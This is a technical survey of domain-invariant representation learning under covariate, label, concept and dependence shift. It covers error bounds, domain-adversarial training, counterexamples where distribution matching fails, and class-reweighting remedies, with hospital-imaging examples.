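# Domain-invariant representation learning when inputs and group–label dependence shift: theory, tests and failures

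## What changes between domains and what is assumed to stay the same

Domain-invariant representation learning aims to produce models that work on data unlike their training data. For example, engineers may train a diagnostic model on one hospital's scans and then install it at another hospital with different machines and patients. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the model will work there. Invariance methods try to find features of the input whose distribution, or whose relation to the label, is the same in every domain (here, every hospital), and restrict the model to those features. Whether this can succeed depends on what differs between the hospitals and what stays the same. Researchers describe these differences and similarities in several sets of terms, which are not always consistent with each other.

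Suppose hospitals A and B both scan patients for a disease. X is the scan, Y is the label (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not), G is the group (here the patient's sex), and E is the domain (here the hospital). *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as one joint distribution of inputs, groups and labels, meaning how often each combination of scan, sex and disease status occurs at that hospital. Hospital A, which supplies the training data, is the source domain, and hospital B, where the model will be used, is the target domain. A representation φ is a function, usually most of the layers of a neural network, that turns a scan into a shorter list of numbers φ(X). A simple classifier then predicts Y from those numbers.

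The standard baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the labelled scans from all the source hospitals and chooses the model with the lowest average error on the pool. ERM does not take into account which hospital a scan came from. If a printed marker in the corner of the image accompanies disease in the pool, the trained model will probably rely on it, and will make errors at a hospital that prints the marker on every scan. Such a marker is a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label differs between domains.

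The methods that can be used for hospital B also depend on which of its data are available. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, make the usual distinction between domain adaptation, which has access to target data, and domain generalization, which does not. In the most common form of adaptation, hospital B provides scans but no diagnoses. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), where the domains are drilling wells, adds a semi-supervised case with a few labelled target samples. In generalization, we do not yet know which hospital will be B. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, describe the aim as working across several unseen targets, not just one. Some settings fit neither description. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, assume a small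 sample of labels and groups from the target, but none of its inputs.

### The shifts and their names

Four kinds of change come up constantly. In the table, P_A and P_B are the distributions at the two hospitals.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | At the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P_A(X) ≠ P_B(X) | P(Y\|X) | B has older patients, so its scans differ, but any given scan means the same chance of disease at both |
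| Label shift | P_A(Y) ≠ P_B(Y) | P(X\|Y) | The disease is commoner at B, but sick patients' scans look alike at both, and so do healthy patients' |
| Concept shift | P_A(Y\|X) ≠ P_B(Y\|X) | Nothing in particular | B's doctors diagnose at an earlier stage, so a scan that counts as healthy at A counts as diseased at B |
| Dependence shift | P_A(Y\|G) ≠ P_B(Y\|G), or P_A(G\|Y) ≠ P_B(G\|Y) | P(G) in the former case, P(Y) in the latter | Half the patients at each hospital are women; 30% of men and 10% of women have the disease at A, and the reverse at B |

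The literature on covariate shift usually starts from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The paper was motivated by sample surveys, where the people observed may differ in their covariates (inputs) from the population of interest. It weights each observation by w(x) = P_B(x)/P_A(x), the density of its covariates in the population (B) divided by their density in the sample (A). For example, if half of B's scans show a certain shadow and only 26% of A's do, each scan from A with the shadow gets a weight of about 1.9 and each one without it gets about 0.7.

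Shimodaira proved that with large samples this weight is the best choice when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X). If the model is correctly specified, using no weights is best. Under covariate shift alone, ERM therefore still approaches the true P(Y|X) if the model is flexible enough to represent it and hospital A has plenty of scans of every kind that B produces.

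Dependence shift is a much newer idea and comes from research on fairness, where the link between group and label matters. The two dominant criteria in that research are demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions for men and women, and equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Roh and colleagues observed that most fair-training methods assume the link between G and Y is the same in training and in use. They measured the link by the correlation coefficient and called any change in it a correlation shift. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) credit them with the idea in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, but call it dependence shift.

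In the table's example, the correlation between being male and having the disease is 0.25 at hospital A and −0.25 at hospital B, although both hospitals have the same share of women and the same overall disease rate of 20%. Roh and colleagues proved that, as long as P(Y) and P(G) stay fixed, the correlation is proportional to the difference between the groups' label rates, which here is 20 percentage points in opposite directions. The condition is needed because, if hospital B admitted more women, the correlation could change while the disease rate within each sex stayed the same. That would instead be demographic shift, in which P(G) changes but P(X,Y|G) does not.

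The older names for these shifts are used less consistently than the table suggests. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, uses covariate shift strictly, for a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. Lin et al. and Zhao et al. define it as any change in P(X), without requiring P(Y|X) to stay fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves concept shift for cases where P(X) does not change, whereas the table does not. When a method is said to handle covariate shift, it helps to check which definition is meant, because under the looser one the method may not address changes in P(Y|X), which are the harder part of the problem.

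*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes covariate shift, in the strict sense, to differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. Population differences plausibly fit that definition, but scanner differences are more doubtful. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats a change of equipment as a change in the function that turns the patient's hidden anatomy into an image. If hospital B's scanner renders healthy tissue as brightly as hospital A's renders a lesion, the same image could show a lesion at A and healthy tissue at B, so P(Y|X) has changed along with P(X).

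Real changes also tend to occur together. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a brain-tumour model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, then used clinically with weaker scanners. The image quality, the patients' ages, the appearance of their brains and the prevalence of the various tumour types all change.

### Four claims about what stays fixed

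Every method in the field assumes that some conditional distribution is the same in every domain. These assumptions are easiest to compare as statements of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no more information about the other. Assuming that P(Y|X) is fixed means assuming that Y and E are independent given X. For example, a doctor who has studied a scan would learn nothing more about the disease from being told which hospital the scan came from.

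Tasche gives a version of this for samples selected from a larger population. The sample and the population differ by covariate shift exactly when selection and label are independent given the features. Castro and colleagues describe a dataset of skin lesions that includes only patients whose examination raised enough suspicion for a biopsy. This selection leaves P(Y|X) unchanged if the suspicion came from the image alone, but generally changes it if doctors also weighed family history, which the image does not show.

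Fixing P(Y|X,G) is a different claim: a given scan *from a patient of a given sex* means the same chance of disease at both hospitals. The two are linked by

P(Y|X) = Σ_g P(Y|X, G=g) · P(G=g|X).

Suppose that, in every domain, a man with a certain scan has an 80% chance of disease and a woman with the same scan has a 40% chance. If three quarters of the patients with that scan at A are men, the chance given the scan alone is 70% there. If only a quarter are men at B, it is 50%. P(Y|X) therefore differs between A and B even though P(Y|X,G) is the same. This difference disappears if the scan reveals the patient's sex, because G then adds nothing to X. Zhao and colleagues assume that P(Y|X,G) is fixed and present this as a consequence of having only covariate and dependence shifts. It does not follow from their definitions, which mention only changes in P(X) and in the joint distribution of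 Y and G, so it is an extra assumption that needs its own justification.

A fixed P(Y|φ(X)) means that patients with the same retained features φ(X) have the same chance of disease at every hospital. This neither follows from a fixed P(Y|X) nor implies it. Suppose φ records only whether the scan shows a shadow, and that at both hospitals, shadows with calcium specks mean disease 90% of the time and shadows without them 50%. If half of the shadows at A have specks and a quarter of those at B do, a shadow means a 70% chance of disease at A and 60% at B. The chances differ because φ discards the specks, which help predict disease and are more common at A.

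By contrast, the printed marker's relation to disease differs between hospitals, so P(Y|X) differs too. But a φ that discards the marker may have the same relation to disease at both. A classifier built on such a φ is called a stable predictor, and the main reason to learn a representation is the hope of finding one.

Fixing P(X|Y,G) instead of P(Y|X,G) means assuming that sick women's scans look the same at both hospitals, as do healthy women's, sick men's and healthy men's, while the disease rate in each sex may change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies this assumption, using the example of a hospital whose model dates from 2019 and whose disease rate has risen by 2023 in only one demographic group. With a single group, the assumption reduces to label shift. If the disease rate within a sex changes, P(X|Y,G) and P(Y|X,G) generally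 cannot both stay fixed.

*No Fair Lunch* (2023) discusses presentation disparities, where the same disease looks different in different groups. If sick men and sick women have different-looking scans, changing the proportion of men among the sick changes P(X|Y), so the ordinary label shift assumption fails, although P(X|Y,G), which also conditions on sex, may stay the same. The paper also describes annotation disparities, where doctors diagnose different groups by different criteria. If doctors at hospital B do this and those at hospital A do not, P(Y|X,G) is unlikely to be the same at both, however similar the patients are.

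Unlabelled scans from B cannot settle which claim is true, because both can fit the scans exactly. Suppose 20% of A's patients have the disease, and a shadow appears on 90% of sick patients' scans and 10% of healthy patients'. Then 26% of A's scans show a shadow. Suppose half of B's scans do. If P(Y|X) is fixed, a patient with a shadow still has a 69% chance of disease and a patient with a clear scan about 3%, so about 36% of B's patients are sick. If P(X|Y) is fixed, B's disease rate must be 50%, and a patient there with a shadow has a 90% chance of disease.

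In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) works through an example with a continuous label and a two-valued feature, where the two assumptions again lead to clearly different label distributions. In another of the paper's cases, an insurer predicting next year's claims from its policyholders' details could reasonably make either assumption.

The choice therefore has to be based on knowledge of how the data arose. A common rule, which Tasche takes from Amos Storkey, is to assume covariate shift if the features cause the label and label shift if the label causes the features. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the picture before it was labelled would have changed the label. Editing would change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, so the image causes that label, but it would not change a pathology result, because the disease causes the image.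 Label shift is then the more natural starting point. The test is hard to apply to labels taken from radiology reports, since the radiologist may also have seen blood results.

### Two aims called invariance

The term "invariant representation" is used for two different goals. Distribution matching trains φ so that φ(X) has the same distribution at both hospitals, which makes φ(X) independent of E. A stable predictor instead requires P(Y|φ(X)) to be the same at both hospitals, which makes Y independent of E given φ(X).

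Neither goal implies the other. A φ that maps every scan to zero matches the distributions, but P(Y|φ(X)) is then the disease rate, so the relation to the label is not preserved if that rate is 20% at A and 50% at B. If instead φ measures the size of the shadow, and a shadow of a given size means the same risk at both hospitals, the relation to the label is stable, but the distributions do not match if B's older patients have larger shadows. A φ that achieves both goals gives φ(X) and Y the same joint distribution in the two domains, which is possible only if the hospitals have the same disease rate.

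Tasche examined a published definition of domain invariance that demanded this joint match, together with sufficiency: φ(X) must retain everything the scan reveals about the label, in both domains. The joint match turned out to be more than the definition needed for its main consequence. With sufficiency, a fixed P(Y|φ(X)) is enough to give a fixed P(Y|X), because

P_A(Y|X) = P_A(Y|φ(X)) = P_B(Y|φ(X)) = P_B(Y|X).

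That chain depends heavily on sufficiency. A φ that drops a spurious marker is usually not sufficient, because the marker did predict the label at the hospital where it was associated with disease.

### How far apart two domains are

Proofs about shifting domains need a measure of the shift's size. One such measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For discrete variables it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. If half of A's patients are women and 80% of B's are, the distance between the two distributions of sex is 0.3. A fixed classifier's error rate is the probability of an event (the prediction and the label disagree), so its error rates at the two hospitals cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the hospitals' joint distributions.

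Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which becomes infinite as soon as P allows something that Q rules out. To avoid this, the Jensen–Shannon version compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to about 0.69, and it is about 0.05 between the two hospitals' distributions of sex. Zhao and colleagues use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is about 0.23 here.

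Both measures reach their maximum whenever the two distributions have no values in common, however close or far apart those values are. This is a problem for scans, because two makes of scanner may never produce the same image. Worse, as Chen and Xia point out, if hospital A has no scans of a certain kind, P_A(Y|X) has no determinate value for them, so the claim that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals is neither true nor false for those scans. The claim is meaningful only where the domains overlap, that is, for inputs that can occur in both.

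Their remedy uses optimal transport, which measures how far the mass of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The plan that minimises this movement plus a small penalty, which makes the plan unique, pairs scans from A mostly with nearby scans from B. Chen and Xia define concept shift as the average difference in label distributions across those pairs. If the two hospitals' inputs have the same distribution and the penalty is zero, every scan pairs with itself and the definition reduces to the ordinary one. Otherwise, the result depends on what counts as nearby. Two scans of the same tumour from different machines may be far apart pixel by pixel but close together in a learned representation, and the definition allows X to be either the pixels or the representation.

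## Proofs about making input distributions match

The theoretical case for distribution matching relies on an upper bound on the error at hospital B. This bound is the sum of the error at hospital A, a distance between the two hospitals' input distributions, and a third term that cannot be measured without labels from B. Matching the input distributions reduces the distance but can increase the third term, and most of the later proofs concern when that happens.

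### An upper bound on the target error

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked which representations let a classifier trained in one domain work in another. Later papers usually cite the version of their answer in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010).

Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Write ε_A(h) and ε_B(h) for the error rates of a classifier h at the two hospitals. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of scans grows, every h in H satisfies

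ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + ½ d_HΔH(A, B) + λ.

The divergence term, ½ d_HΔH, is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees at A and how often it disagrees at B. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest value of ε_A + ε_B that a single classifier in H can reach. If h misclassifies 5% of A's patients, the divergence term is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, then h misclassifies at most 19% of B's patients.

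To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. When h is wrong about a patient at B, either h* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree, so ε_B(h) is at most ε_B(h*) plus their disagreement rate at B. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate at A by at most ½ d_HΔH. The two classifiers can disagree about a patient at A only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_A(h) + ε_A(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

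The divergence has two advantages over total variation distance. It is never larger, because it considers only differences that could lead to errors by classifiers in H, and it can be estimated from unlabelled scans. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the simpler quantity d_H, which uses single classifiers instead of pairs, can be estimated from the error of a classifier trained to tell the hospitals apart. One marks A's scans 0 and B's scans 1, trains a classifier on the mixture and measures its error e on fresh scans. The estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it is always right.

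No such estimate exists for λ because it depends on B's labels. Ben-David and colleagues treated a small λ as a precondition because, if no classifier does well at both hospitals, training at A cannot be expected to produce one.

### Training an encoder against a domain classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the first two terms of the bound into a training objective. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. An encoder turns the scan into φ(X). A label head predicts disease from φ(X) and learns only from A's scans, which have diagnoses. A domain classifier predicts the scan's hospital from φ(X) and learns from both hospitals' scans. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the domain classifier's loss as binary cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the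 probability the classifier assigns to the correct hospital.

The combined objective is

L = L_label − α · L_domain,

where α sets the weight of the second part. The encoder and the label head change so as to lower L, while the domain classifier changes so as to raise it, which means lowering its own loss. The encoder therefore moves towards features that predict disease at A but do not reveal the hospital.

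Ordinary training software adjusts every part of a network to lower a loss, and here the encoder has to raise one. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. On the forward pass, the layer hands φ(X) on unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment) by −α before it reaches the encoder. With μ for the step size, one training step is then

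- encoder: θ_φ ← θ_φ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ_φ − α · ∂L_domain/∂θ_φ)
- label head: θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_label/∂θ_y
- domain classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

After training, only the encoder and the label head remain in use.

If each batch holds equally many scans from A and B, the best possible domain classifier has a loss of ln 2 − JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of φ(X). If φ recorded only the patient's sex, and half of A's patients and 80% of B's were women, this loss would be about 0.64. The best classifier's loss reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, only when the distributions match exactly. In practice, a weak domain classifier can have a loss of 0.69 even when the distributions differ.

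DANN's objective has no term for λ. Ganin and colleagues recognised that the error at B can be low only if some classifier does well at both hospitals. But when the encoder is also trained, every available classifier takes φ(X) as its input, so λ changes whenever φ does.

### An exact match that reverses the labels

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed how badly matching input distributions can fail. (These are not the Zhao and colleagues who studied fairness under covariate and dependence shifts.) In their example, the input is a single number. Hospital A's inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Hospital B's inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "predict 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct for every patient at both hospitals, so λ is zero.

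Now let φ add 1 to A's inputs and subtract 1 from B's. At both hospitals φ(X) is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. Four patients show what happens to the labels:

| Hospital | Input X | Label Y | φ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The label is 1 at A when φ(X) is above ½ and at B when φ(X) is below ½. For any given value of φ(X), a classifier's prediction is right at one hospital and wrong at the other. So ε_A + ε_B = 1 for every classifier, and one that makes no errors at A is wrong about every patient at B.

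The Ben-David bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but it now guarantees only that the error at B is at most 100%. If φ turned B's inputs into 2 − X instead of X − 1, the two distributions would still match exactly, but the label would be 1 when φ's output is above ½ at both hospitals, so a single classifier would be perfect. Both versions of φ reach the lowest possible label loss at A and the highest possible domain loss, so DANN's objective has the same value for both and cannot be used to choose the better one.

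The example shows how P(Y|X) can be fixed while P(Y|φ(X)) is not. One rule labels every input correctly at both hospitals, so nothing in the data contradicts a fixed P(Y|X). Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, gave the general reason. For discrete inputs,

P_B(Y=1 | φ(X)=z) = Σ P(Y=1|x) · P_B(x) / Σ P_B(x),

where both sums run over all inputs x that φ maps to z. This is an average of P(Y=1|x), weighted by how common each x is at hospital B. At A the weights are different, so the average is usually different too, unless φ is invertible and each z comes from just one x. The shadows with and without calcium specks were a mild case, with a 70% chance of disease at A and 60% at B. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the two hospitals give all the weight to different inputs, and those inputs have opposite labels.

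Johansson and colleagues also proved that, compared with using X directly, a representation φ(X) cannot increase the divergence term or reduce λ, because classifiers based on φ(X) are a subset of those based on X. DANN minimises the divergence term but ignores any increase in λ.

### A bound with a labelling term

Zhao and colleagues then proved an upper bound that contains the missing quantity explicitly. Write f_A(x) for P_A(Y=1|x) and f_B(x) for P_B(Y=1|x). Their bound is

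ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + d(A, B) + min{ E_A|f_A − f_B|, E_B|f_A − f_B| },

where d is another divergence based on disagreements between classifiers. The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions, taken over A's or B's inputs, whichever gives the smaller figure. Applied to φ(X) in the example above, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, so the bound attributes the failure entirely to the labels.

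The first theorem in Ben-David and colleagues' 2010 paper already included the labelling term, with a stricter distance between the input distributions. They expected the labelling term to be small in practice and concentrated on the distance.

The newer bound also needs a condition on the set of classifiers H, although Zhao and colleagues state it for any H. Suppose H contains only "always healthy" and "always sick", everyone at A is healthy, everyone at B is sick, and the scans clearly show who is sick. "Always healthy" then has no errors at A and is always wrong at B. Yet all three terms on the right of the bound are zero, because constant classifiers cannot distinguish the hospitals and the labelling function is the same at both. The proof works if H also contains the labelling functions, or if total variation distance replaces d.

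Under covariate shift the last term is zero, and Zhao and colleagues note that matching the inputs and keeping the source error small is then enough to keep the target error small. This holds for a fixed set of features if P(Y|features) is the same at both hospitals. It is not guaranteed while φ is still being trained, because the last term then compares the labelling functions of φ(X), which may differ between the hospitals.

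### The cost of unequal label rates

The same paper has a lower bound, which applies when the hospitals have different disease rates. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, here with base-2 logarithms so that its maximum is 1. Let d(Y_A, Y_B) be this distance between the two hospitals' label distributions, and let Ŷ be the prediction that a classifier makes from φ(X). The triangle inequality gives

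d(Y_A, Y_B) ≤ d(Y_A, Ŷ_A) + d(Ŷ_A, Ŷ_B) + d(Ŷ_B, Y_B).

The middle term is at most d(φ_A, φ_B), the distance between the distributions of φ(X), because processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The outer terms compare true and predicted disease rates at a single hospital. The two rates differ by at most the error rate ε, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, so each outer distance is at most √ε. Therefore

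√ε_A + √ε_B ≥ d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(φ_A, φ_B).

If the right-hand side is not negative, squaring both sides and using (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) gives the theorem:

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ [ d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(φ_A, φ_B) ]².

Suppose half of A's patients and 90% of B's have the disease, and φ makes the two groups' input distributions match exactly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions is 0.147, so the error rates on A and B must sum to at least 0.073.

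An elementary argument gives a much larger figure. If φ(X) has the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only φ(X) predicts disease at the same rate r at both. Its error rate is at least |r − 0.5| at A and at least |0.9 − r| at B, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4 whatever r is.

Both bounds are correct, but the first is very loose. When r = 0.7, the error at each hospital must be at least 0.2. The proof allows each outer distance to be as large as √0.2, or 0.45, but the actual distances between the true and predicted rates are only 0.17 and 0.22, so inferring errors from distances gives values that are far too small. The final squaring step weakens the bound by up to another factor of two when the errors are mostly at one hospital. With no errors at A, for instance, the line before that step gives an error of at least 0.147 at B.

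The information-theoretic bound loses more when the difference in disease rates is small, because it shrinks roughly with the square of that difference. If B's rate is 70% instead of 90%, the elementary bound falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the information-theoretic bound from 0.073 to 0.015. No argument from the disease rates alone could give a bound above 0.4 when B's rate is 90%. Suppose φ(X) equals the label at A, and at B is 1 for half of the patients, all of them sick, and 0 for the rest. Then φ(X) has the same distribution at A and B, and the classifier that predicts φ(X) is always right at A and wrong about 40% of patients at B.

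When the match is imperfect, the same reasoning gives

ε_A + ε_B ≥ |P_A(Y=1) − P_B(Y=1)| − TV(φ_A, φ_B),

where TV is total variation distance. Some difference between the distributions of φ(X) is therefore necessary for accuracy at both hospitals if their disease rates differ. Giving each hospital its own encoder does not avoid the problem, as Zhao and colleagues proved in a corollary. They also ran DANN on digit images whose label rates differed, and its target accuracy peaked early and then declined.

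Equal disease rates do not guarantee success, however. In the one-dimensional example, half the labels are 1 at both hospitals and both lower bounds are zero, but the errors always sum to 1.

### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

Choosing between X − 1 and 2 − X for B's inputs is one case of a difficulty that affects every method, not only DANN. As Johansson and colleagues summarise the result, Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that a fixed P(Y|X) and a small d_HΔH are not enough to determine the labels at B.

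The one-dimensional example illustrates why. Suppose the inputs at hospital B are fixed, but the label could be 1 only below 1½ or only above 1½. Both cases are compatible with a fixed P(Y|X), because A has no inputs in B's range. If H contains only classifiers that depend on X + 1 at A and X − 1 at B, the divergence is also zero. A learning algorithm receives identical data in both cases, however many unlabelled scans it is given, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier is right about any given patient at B in one case and wrong in the other. Its two error rates at B therefore sum to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

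A second example, from Johansson and colleagues, shows that the difficulty remains even when a perfect representation exists. Each patient has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and is sick if x₂ is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs at hospital A and the same sign at hospital B, but each measurement alone has the same distribution at both hospitals. A φ that keeps only x₂ gives a perfect classifier at both. A φ that keeps only x₁ matches the distributions just as well, but predicting disease when x₁ is negative is always right at A and always wrong at B.

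This example also shows an error in the version of the bound that Ganin and colleagues quote, which measures divergence with single classifiers (d_H) rather than with disagreements between pairs. If H contains thresholds on one measurement at a time, no classifier in H can tell the hospitals apart, so d_H is zero, and the x₂ rule makes λ zero. That version therefore implies that the x₁ rule has zero error at B, but its error there is 1. The later version, which uses pairs, avoids this problem because the x₁ and x₂ rules agree about every patient at A and disagree about every patient at B, so ½ d_HΔH is 1.

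### Overlap and lost information

These constructions depend on B having kinds of patients that A lacks. With enough overlap, A's labels are sufficient to learn P(Y|X) for all of B's patients, and Shimodaira's weights give a consistent estimate of the error at B. Johansson and colleagues argue that matching is unnecessarily strict in that case. If A has patients of every age and B has only older ones, A's data already cover B, and a good classifier doesn't need the two distributions to be equal.

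Common measures of distance between distributions do not capture whether the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues constructed two pairs of distributions, one where the source fully covered the target and one where it did not. The maximum mean discrepancy, a popular measure based on comparing the averages of smooth functions, was smaller for the pair without full coverage, even though only the other pair allows reliable adaptation.

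Their alternative bound on the error at B has three terms:

1. The error at A, weighted by P_B(z)/P_A(z) for feature values z whose density at A is above a chosen threshold, and unweighted for the others.
2. The extra probability that B places on feature values that are rare at A, multiplied by the largest possible loss.
3. The excess information loss η, the average additional loss over B's patients that comes from P_B(Y|φ(X)) being different from P_A(Y|φ(X)).

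In the example of shadows and calcium specks, a classifier that predicts disease whenever a scan shows a shadow is wrong about 30% of patients with shadows at A and 40% at B. If half of B's scans show a shadow and the error rate on clear scans is the same at both hospitals, η is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The first two terms can be estimated from both hospitals' data, but η depends on B's labels. It is zero if φ is invertible, but the reason for learning φ was to increase the overlap, and an invertible φ cannot do that. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that under suitable smoothness assumptions a nearly invertible φ keeps η small. That would justify training the encoder so that the input can be reconstructed from φ(X).

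They also tested DANN on handwritten digits, removing entire digit classes from the target data so that the source still covered every remaining class. The more classes they removed, the worse DANN did on the target. When they kept the encoder and refitted only the label head using target labels, the model did almost as well as one trained entirely on target labels. The encoder had evidently kept the information needed to recognise the digits, but a label head trained on the source could not use it correctly on the target.

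Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, replaced the inequalities with an equation. They assumed that the label head outputs exactly P_A(Y|φ(X)) and measured its loss by cross-entropy. The loss at B then equals the loss at A plus two differences. The first comes from the change in P(Y|φ(X)), averaged over B's patients, and the second comes from the change in the distribution of φ(X), with P_A(Y|φ(X)) held fixed. Matching removes only the second difference. In Zhao and colleagues' reversed example, the second difference is zero, but the first is infinite because the label head gives zero probability to every true label at B.

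Wu and colleagues also proved that the second difference is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of φ(X), multiplied by the greatest uncertainty about the label for any value of φ(X) at A. If φ(X) determines the label at A, a mismatch in φ(X) adds no loss by itself, and all the additional loss at B comes from changes in the label relation. The case for matching is therefore weaker where the classifier is already nearly certain.

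### Reweighting the classes

Unequal disease rates are the part of the problem with the most developed remedy. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the information-theoretic lower bound to more than two classes and proposed matching something else. A representation satisfies generalized label shift if

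P_A(φ(X)|Y) = P_B(φ(X)|Y)

for every label. Sick patients then have the same distribution of features at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients, while the disease rate may differ. Ordinary label shift makes this demand of the scans themselves, which fails if the hospitals use different scanners. The generalized version requires it only of the features. A representation that always gives the true label satisfies it, although the same representation violates exact matching whenever the disease rates differ.

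If the condition holds, a classifier that uses φ(X) has the same error rate at both hospitals among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients. Each hospital's overall error is a weighted average of these two rates, so ε_A + ε_B is at most twice the larger rate. A's labels are enough to estimate that rate.

The condition also implies that weighting each patient at A with label y by w_y = P_B(y)/P_A(y) makes A's distribution of φ(X) equal to B's. With disease rates of 50% at A and 90% at B, the weights are 1.8 for sick patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. The modified version of DANN therefore matches B's features to the reweighted features from A.

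Since B's disease rate is unknown, the weights have to be estimated. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. At A, where half the patients are sick, 45% of all patients are sick and test positive, and 5% are healthy and test positive. Suppose that 82% of B's patients test positive. Under generalized label shift, the weights solve

0.45 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.82
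0.05 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.18,

which gives 1.8 and 0.2. The general method writes these equations with the classifier's confusion matrix (its rates of each combination of prediction and true label). Because the exact solution can be unstable with limited data, Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the best-fitting non-negative weights and update them gradually during training.

The repair requires every class to occur at A and the confusion matrix to be invertible. More importantly, matching the reweighted distributions does not by itself produce generalized label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that it does if the feature values divide into separate regions, one for each label, and each region holds the same label at both hospitals. Checking this last condition requires B's labels, and the condition fails in the reversed example. The label rates there are equal and the distributions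 already match perfectly, so both weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

Training can also settle on the wrong weights. The weights start at 1. If the encoder matches the unweighted distributions before the weights change, and the classifier makes no errors at A, then the classifier predicts disease for half the patients at each hospital. The equations therefore return weights of 1, although the correct weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues state more generally that once training has converged in this way, the estimate is stable but not necessarily correct.

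The method nevertheless worked well in experiments. On 100 artificial digit-recognition tasks with unequal class frequencies, it beat DANN every time, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain was 8.14 points with the true weights. In another test with imbalanced digits, DANN reached 83.2% accuracy. Applying the true weights to the label loss alone raised this to 84.5%, while applying them to the domain loss alone raised it to 94.4%. This fits the lower bound, since it is the unweighted domain loss that pushes the predicted class rates together. The figures are each model's best test accuracy during training, and picking that point in practice would require target labels.

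Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that some methods that match both P(φ(X)) and P(φ(X)|Y) are attempting the impossible. With two labels the proof takes a line. If P(φ(X)|Y) is the same at both hospitals, the difference between their distributions of φ(X) is

[P_A(Y=1) − P_B(Y=1)] · [P(φ(X)|Y=1) − P(φ(X)|Y=0)].

When the disease rates differ, this is zero only if sick and healthy patients have identical features, in which case φ(X) contains no information about the disease. With more labels, the result requires that no class's feature distribution be a combination of the others'.

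Luo and Ren also tightened part of the theory of reweighting. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had bounded the difference between ε_A and ε_B using a term for changes in P(φ(X)|Y), multiplied by the number of classes minus one. In Luo and Ren's bound, the multiplier does not grow with the number of classes, but the term for unequal label rates is generally larger. Their bound is therefore tighter when the shift is mainly in P(φ(X)|Y).

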